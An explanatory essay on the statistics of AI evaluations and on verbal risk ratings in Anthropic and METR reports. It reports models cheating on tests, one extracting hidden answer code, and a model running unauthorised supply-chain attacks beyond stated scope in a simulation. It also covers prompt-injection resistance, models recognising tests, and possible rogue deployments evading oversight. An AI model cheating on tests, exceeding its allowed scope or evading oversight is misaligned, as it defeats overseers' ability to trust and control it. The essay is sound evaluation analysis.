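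Real models fall somewhere between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which is much closer to Model B. Their setting made the models' answers less random than in many other coding tests, so repeated runs may disagree more often elsewhere.

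Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges "at least once". That is 91%, but a challenge the model solved in one attempt out of many counts as much as one it solved every time. This may be the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attack has worked, but a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know how many challenges it solves on every attempt.

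An attacker may need to succeed only once, so some tests of defences require the model to resist every attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards published with the model, includes a test in which the model faces *n* attempts to trick it into giving harmful help and passes only if it resists all *n*. The card also gives a rate per query for prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads while working. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% before. That rise of less than four percentage points cut the failure rate about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

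### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon summarizes many passes and failures as a single task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon.

METR first estimates how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. The current set has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours and fall into about 80 families of similar tasks.

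The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure and checks for cheating.

Next, METR fits a curve to the results. For a task of length *t*, the curve gives the model's probability of success as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. A computer searches for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task that comes from a large family. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks become longer.

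A model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon drops from one hour to 15 minutes but the 50% horizon is still four hours, so a headline that gives only the 50% horizon does not show the difference.

A time horizon is therefore the output of a statistical model rather than a simple count. METR can report a four-hour horizon without testing a task of exactly four hours, because the horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

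Finally, METR uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on the tasks it happened to use. It draws task families at random from the real set, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Each draw can repeat some items and omit others. METR fits a new curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

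For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about eleven times the lower. METR has since re-measured the model with a larger set of tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Horizons published under different versions of the method may therefore not be comparable.

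### Misreadings of the time horizon

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original time-horizon paper, published a list of common misinterpretations of time horizons through METR. One is that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. The five hours refer to how long the tasks take a human, and models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster.

Time horizon estimates are imprecise. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to find the same tasks difficult, but he saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

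People also apply the horizon to work that METR did not test. Its tasks are mostly in software and research. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, the tasks need little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, but an experienced engineer who knew the code might need much less time.

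A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand the model every shorter task. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the example above, where *h* = 4 hours and β = 1, the formula puts the 98% horizon at about five minutes. Even that figure would not be very reliable, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

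According to Kwa, measuring a 99% horizon would require a much larger and better test, with about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths and far fewer than 1% of all tasks faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Kwa puts more weight on the long-run trend. METR's estimates for successive models rose from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one of them has little effect on the estimated growth rate.

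### Scoring a run in which the model cheated

Some runs are hard to classify as passes or failures. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one example from METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

Cheating is common enough to affect results. AISI found it in all its evaluations of cyber capability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If a model succeeds honestly in 50 runs out of 100, cheats in 14 and fails in 36, its success rate is 50% when cheating counts as failure and 64% when it counts as success. Leaving out the 14 cheating runs gives 50 out of 86, or 58%.

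The choice had a far greater effect on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) calculated in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

No task in METR's set is longer than 30 hours, so the two larger results come from extending the curve well past the data. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. That is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

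Each of the three treatments has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving it out changes the mix of tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The interval in "11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40" covers uncertainty about which tasks METR sampled, but not about what should count as success.

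### What a 95% confidence interval claims

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 95% is a frequency too, and it describes the method used to calculate the interval. If testers repeated an evaluation a thousand times, each time with a fresh random sample of tasks, and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 950 of the intervals should contain the true value. This doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon has a 95% probability of lying within its interval, although that is the usual reading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, contrast confidence intervals with credible intervals. A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true value, but to calculate one, an analyst has to choose a probability distribution for the true value before seeing the results and then update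 it.

Both kinds of interval depend on the analyst's assumptions about how the data were generated. METR's bootstrap varies the tasks and the attempts but keeps the shape of the curve and the recorded human times fixed. In March 2026 a researcher at METR examined the effect of varying those too. About 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of the researcher's estimate of the true task length. Where METR had relied on experts' estimates, 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they seem, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to be among them.

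The researcher recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest one, under several alternatives.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

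Surprisingly, changing failures on very easy tasks to successes makes the horizon shorter. The standard curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails such tasks. A few failures flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Claude Opus 4.6 was so close to the limit of the test that there were few long tasks to offset this effect.

Most of the reasonable alternatives gave results inside METR's original intervals, and the researcher still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of the alternatives also lowered the recent 50% horizons. Readers can't tell from a wide interval that the errors it leaves out may be mostly in one direction.

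### Error bars for ordinary test scores

Most AI tests produce a percentage of correct answers, and for years developers usually published it without a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on that population. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

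For the invented evaluation log with usable help in 20 of 200 attempts, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 6% to 14%. Testers would need four times as many attempts to halve its width.

This formula assumes that every question is an independent draw, which is often false. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this on real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. He also advised comparing two models question by question when they take the same test. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so the difference between their scores is usually more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

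Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue that testers should not use the method with fewer than a few hundred data points. Many of the most demanding tests are smaller than that, because experts have to write and check each task. In simulations where Bowyer and colleagues knew the true success rate, the standard "95%" interval on 100 questions contained that rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because the standard error and the width of the interval are then both zero.

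AISI recorded perfect scores of this kind late in 2026, when it tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The standard formula gives an interval from 100% to 100% for both models. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that still gives sensible results for scores at or near 0% and 100%. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the Wilson interval is 76% to 100%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a related Bayesian method, also performed best on simulated pass-or-fail data.

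Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, respectively. These runs alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this task, though it may well be.

Running the same tasks again does little to improve predictions of how a model will perform on new ones. In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, each model attempted 99 problems five times each, giving 495 results. Treating those as 495 independent trials gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, because five runs on one problem mostly show how hard that problem is. For performance on those 99 problems alone, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. With properly calculated intervals for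 new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 16 models. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%, and narrowing it further would have required more problems.

The correction can be larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how models reason in strategic games, adjusted its intervals for repeated trials that share a prompt and a game. This made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

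### Failures that never appeared in testing

The bootstrap gives no useful interval when a safety test finds no failures, which is the result testers often hope for. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that if every result in a sample is zero, every resampled data set is also all zeros, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The true rate could still be above zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem in small samples with high success rates by adding invented observations, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones.

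When a model passes every test run, testers can still put an upper bound on its failure rate. If a model fails 1% of the time, the probability that it completes 300 independent runs without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make this even less likely. Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can therefore put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For other numbers of runs, dividing three by the number of runs approximates the 95% upper bound.

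| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, because 300 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of 0.5%, one in a billion or zero. A Bayesian who initially considers every failure rate equally plausible would be 95% confident after the test that the rate is below 1%, and would use Laplace's rule of succession to put the probability that the next run fails at 1/302. Someone who starts out thinking that failures are very rare would give a much lower probability after the same test.

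This bound assumes that the trials are independent. If testers ran 30 prompts ten times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they have tested only 30 cases, and the bound is 9.5%. Testers also cannot sample at random from every situation that users will create, so they write the tests they can think of. OpenAI revised its system card for GPT-6 Astra to add that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

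A very low failure rate can still produce many failures over enough uses. If a model fails once in a million uses on average, ten million independent uses produce ten failures on average. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. Yet testers who ran this model 300 times would have a 99.97% chance of seeing no failures.

### From a test rate to a real-world probability

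In September 2026 AISI published results on whether OpenAI's models carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people's programs rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

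The 29.2% applies to a pre-release version of the model working on a security test inside AISI's simulation. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When the model asked for permission to attack, as it often did, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI stated that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. AISI considered the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

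Most people who use GPT-6 Astra will never create these conditions, so a person who asks for help with a letter does not face a 29.2% risk of a supply-chain attack.

Test designers often choose difficult cases. OpenAI's system card includes tests built around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average use. If a model fails on 10% of difficult requests and 0.01% of ordinary ones, and one request in 10,000 is difficult, its overall failure rate is about 0.011%. If one request in 100 is difficult, the overall rate is about 0.11%, even though the model and its test results are the same.

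Test conditions can raise or lower a measured rate. Evaluators usually limit how much computing a model can use on a task, and AISI has found that raising the limit changes the measured capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made Zero Energy, where models achieved perfect scores, easier than a real attack: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. However, AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

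To estimate the probability of real harm from a test rate, an analyst has to multiply that rate by quantities the test did not measure. For example, a developer might expect ten million uses of a new model in its first year and guess that one in 100,000 will resemble a test in which the model attempted an unauthorised attack 30% of the time. That makes 100 such uses and about 30 attempts. If the developer also believes that its safeguards will stop 99% of attempts, it should expect 0.3 successful attacks, and the probability of at least one is about 26%.

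Only the 30% comes from the test. If one use in 10,000 resembles the test instead of one in 100,000, the probability of at least one successful attack rises from 26% to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards succeed or fail independently each time, which would be wrong if an attacker found a way around them and used it repeatedly. A confidence interval around the 30% would not account for either of these uncertainties. The 26% is the developer's credence, even though it is calculated partly from a measured frequency.

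## Risk levels stated in words

Developers often state such an assessment in a word or two instead of a percentage. Anthropic plans to publish a report on catastrophic risk every three to six months. The February edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict on each of four threats.

| Threat | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | An AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" |
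| Automated research and development | AI speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm | "Very low" |
| Existing types of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain them | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups build weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

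Anthropic gives no percentages for these ratings. Just after them, it calls the risk "low" for all four threats, including those rated "very low", even though "low" is a step above "very low" in the ratings. Automated research is the only "very low" threat without the words "but not negligible". Perhaps Anthropic considers that risk the smallest of the four, or perhaps the writers attached no importance to the phrase.

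In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi wrote that he did not think there was a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", which left the conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic gives some numbers for the size of a harm or the likelihood of a step towards it, but these do not define a range for each rating.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from its own models' behaviour several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use that summer. The February 2026 rating, which focused on Claude Opus 4.6, was almost the same. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", so it kept the same label for a risk it thought had risen.

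In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing is unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow, in a way that could affect its behavior.

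Without a scale, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large that change was. Suppose "very low" means less than 1% and "low" means 1% to 10%. A rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would change the wording from "very low" to "low", but a rise from 0.01% to 0.9% would not. The increase in April could therefore have been larger than the one in August.

In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". If "low" was meant strictly, the increase came before August, and "remains" is a strange word for a rating that had changed. More likely Anthropic was using "low" loosely, to include "very low". In that case, a reader who compared the June and August documents would find the same word in both and miss the increase.

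Journalists can lose the distinction too. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave Anthropic's view of the risk as "low, but not negligible", omitting the word "very". Six months later, Anthropic dropped "very" from its own assessment, and that change was the main news about misalignment in its new report.

thezvi notes that Anthropic's August report also changes February's rating for chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same report. For eleven months, up to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build such weapons did not cover those conversations. The February rating was a credence based on what Anthropic's assessors knew at the time, and their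 information was evidently incomplete.

### What the ratings refer to

It is unclear whether a rating of "very low" for sabotage describes the probability of sabotage or the amount that sabotage adds to the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic is mainly concerned with sabotage that would greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by a proportional 50% or more. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2% without sabotage and 3% with it. If sabotage has a probability of 1%, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. Somebody might call either the 1% or the 0.01% "very low", but the first is a hundred times the second.

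The meaning of a stated level of catastrophic risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, just as the meaning of p(doom) depends on what counts as doom. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It deliberately uses the term's plain meaning instead of a legal definition with thresholds.

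A rating may also describe expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. The February report discusses the likelihood and magnitude of sabotage separately, then gives one verdict. According to thezvi, the August report defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This quantity can be large even when many people would call the probability low. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual probability of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

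Analytic confidence, meaning how good the evidence behind a probability is, should be kept separate from the probability itself. The February verdict on novel weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which keeps the two separate. In August, Anthropic let uncertainty change the rating itself. It wrote that its arguments about misalignment "likely still support" a "very low" rating, but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

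A team can reasonably raise its stated risk level when it becomes less confident in its safety argument. Suppose it thinks that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed. If its confidence in the argument falls from 99% to 90%, its credence in a catastrophe rises from about 0.15% to 0.59%. But a team could also raise its rating to "low" as a precaution, without changing its credence, and the published rating would be the same in both cases.

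Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February. thezvi reports that in August Anthropic raised the rating to "low" and was less confident in it. According to Axios, Anthropic was less sure of its assessment of Model 2, which it uses internally and does not plan to release, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities.

Finally, Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. The marginal risk is what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The industry-wide risk, which Anthropic also calls absolute, is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five companies sell equally helpful models, and the probability of an attack is 5% if at least one of the models is on sale and 1% if none is. Withdrawing any one model would leave the probability at 5%, so each company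 could truthfully put its marginal risk at zero, even though the five models together add four percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives only one rating for each threat, and readers have to check the detailed sections to find out which kind of risk it describes.

### Multiplying words

The August report separates the risk from misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists ("known") from the risk from severe misalignment that may have escaped notice. The unknown kind can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the expected harm is the probability that the misalignment occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

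Anthropic rates most of the factors in words. The table follows thezvi's list of the report's main claims.

| Misalignment | Occurrence | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

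Anthropic concludes from these ratings that the combined risk is "very low", before it adds its allowance for uncertainty. But there is no fixed rule for multiplying words. Suppose that "low" means 1% to 10% and that a risk is the product of three "low" factors. The product can then be anywhere from 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A tenfold range in each factor becomes a thousandfold range in the product. For a reader who thinks "low" can go up to 20%, the top of the product's range is eight times higher, at 0.8%.

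The example also treats all three factors as fractions, but expected harm is measured in lives, dollars or some other unit. An analyst could express it as a share of the worst possible outcome, but if that outcome is the death of all eight billion people, 1% to 10% of it is 80 million to 800 million deaths. Nobody would call that harm "low", so "low" needs a different scale for each factor.

Multiplying the factors also understates the risk if all of them would be higher should one assumption prove false. Anthropic's case rests heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have such capabilities, and that each of the three factors is 50% if they do and 5% if they don't.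 Each factor then averages 7.25%, which is still "low", and multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.04%. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 0.5³, or 0.64%, about 17 times as high.

thezvi's objection to one of the ratings is of this kind. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent the harm from pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. He replies that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it, and is therefore unlikely to have prevented the harm. The third factor has to be the fraction of harm that gets through in a world where detection has already failed, which may be much higher than the fraction in general.

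An overall risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so, as thezvi points out, its overall rating could not have been less than "low". Several "very low" risks can also add up to a "low" one. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which misalignment might lead to catastrophe. If each had an independent probability of 0.5%, the probability of at least one would be about 4%.

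Anthropic gives numbers for the risk from novel biological weapons. According to thezvi, it estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a probability between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the risk would be about ten times higher, between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches the range of overall estimates that thezvi reports.

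The top of that range is 0.2% a year. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so the expected damage would be at least as great as from a 2% annual chance of another COVID-19. The report sums up biological risk as "low, but not negligible". That may accurately describe the probability, or what Anthropic's own models add to it, but it would understate the expected damage.

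### What agreement on a word establishes

METR has tested Anthropic's models and also reviewed its verdicts on their risk. In March 2026, after seeing an unredacted version of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

METR's agreement came with considerable reservations. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was concerned that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests, which would make the results less informative. It also knew of minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a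 major incident.

Those weeks are evidence, but they cannot establish a very low risk by themselves. If serious incidents happen at random, the 95% upper bound on their rate after six weeks without one is about one every two weeks. The quiet period is much more reassuring to someone who expects a dangerous model to cause smaller trouble first than to someone who thinks it would wait for a good opportunity.

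In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely.

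METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A headline such as "METR backs Anthropic's risk rating" would be accurate but would mislead readers into thinking that METR had found the report's argument convincing.

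The shared word also doesn't show that the two organisations assign the same probability. If Anthropic's probability were 0.01% and METR's were 0.5%, fifty times higher, both might well choose "very low". People who agree about the danger can also choose different words. thezvi was inclined to rate the risk from misalignment in August as "medium" where Anthropic rated it "low", but he too thought that catastrophic harm in the near term was clearly unlikely. He may think the risk is more probable than Anthropic does, or he may have the same probability in mind and use "medium" for smaller risks than Anthropic would.

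### "Cannot rule out"

In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because, as Axios put it, the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is a capability level in OpenAI's safety rules. The statement is about what the model can do, so it does not give a probability that anyone will use Astra to cause harm. It also does not give a probability that Astra has the capability. OpenAI could have made the statement whether its credence that Astra has the capability was 3% or 90%.

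"Cannot rule out" means that the tests so far do not exclude a possibility to the standard the speaker requires. If a company rules out a possibility only when its probability is below 1%, readers can conclude only that the probability is at least 1%.

Suppose testers want to rule out a success rate of 20% or more on a difficult attack. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%, so the testers cannot rule out 20%. If it fails ten more, the upper bound falls to 14%, so they can rule it out. Only the amount of testing has changed. A developer that tests very little can therefore rule out almost nothing, which makes "cannot rule out" a reason for caution but a bad basis for comparing two companies' models.

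### The case for and against numbers

Outside reviewers also state risk levels in words. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against countermeasures.

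The executive summary gives no probability for this. "Plausibly" applies only to whether agents were in a position to start a rogue deployment, not to how likely they were to do so or how likely a catastrophe would then be. Someone who fully accepts METR's verdict could put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.01% or at 1%.

That difference matters a great deal for policy. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year at an annual probability of 0.01% and $100 billion a year at 1%. A safeguard that costs $10 billion a year and removes the risk entirely would be worth the money only at the higher probability.

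A report may state a risk in words because its writers don't agree on a number. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote about automated research that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It called the impacts "at least plausible" if AI becomes able to do nearly everything that people do in research. Team members with credences from 5% to 70% could all agree to that statement. They could also publish "5% to 70%", which would show readers how much they disagreed.

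Numbers can also look more precise than the evidence behind them. METR had evidence about what the agents could do and how closely the companies watched them, and words such as "means" and "opportunity" correspond closely to that evidence. To give the probability of a catastrophe, METR would have had to guess about matters it had not investigated. This is a good argument against a bare "0.3%", but a weaker one against a wide range with an explanation. When a report uses words, readers have to do the guessing instead, and experiments have shown that they attach very different percentages to the same phrase.

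METR's relations with the companies may also have some influence. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the developers and that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Giving a probability for each company would have invited such comparisons, though giving a single range for all four would not have.

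One practical advantage of ranges is that they give readers a figure to dispute. thezvi could call Anthropic's 5% to 20% for the release of a finished novel biological weapon "crazy low", point to the historical record of accidents, and ask how many groups Anthropic had in mind. He had no figure to dispute when he preferred "medium" to "low" for misalignment.

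## How calibration is defined and measured

A probability stated as a number, unlike one stated in words, can also be checked for calibration once the outcomes are known. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if 10% of the events she assigns a probability of 10% happen, 70% of those she assigns 70% happen, and in general a share *q* of those she assigns probability *q* happen.

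Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. If a forecaster gives an AI system a 10% chance of winning a prize and it wins, she may have misjudged it, or this may have been the one time in ten. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, point out that tomorrow's weather cannot prove a forecaster wrong if she states a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but a long series of days can. Likewise, nobody can tell whether a single 10% estimate in a risk report was calibrated, but they can check the developer's estimates as a set once enough of the outcomes are known.

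*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) notes that calibration resembles the frequency theory of probability but needs no repeated trials under constant conditions. The days on which a forecaster says 30% may have nothing else in common. Her forecasts define the reference class, so even someone who, like de Finetti, denies that true probabilities exist can check her calibration.

Forecasters' stated probabilities can differ greatly from how often the events occur. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on commentators who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but 15% came true, while pessimists gave bleak scenarios 70%, and 12% came true.

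### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation. A point below the diagonal means that events happened less often than forecast. In June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had 107,962 forecasts in its 10% group, and the events happened 9% of the time, so that point was slightly below the diagonal.

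Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early table of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), comparing 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed.

| Forecast probability of rain | Share of cases with rain |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

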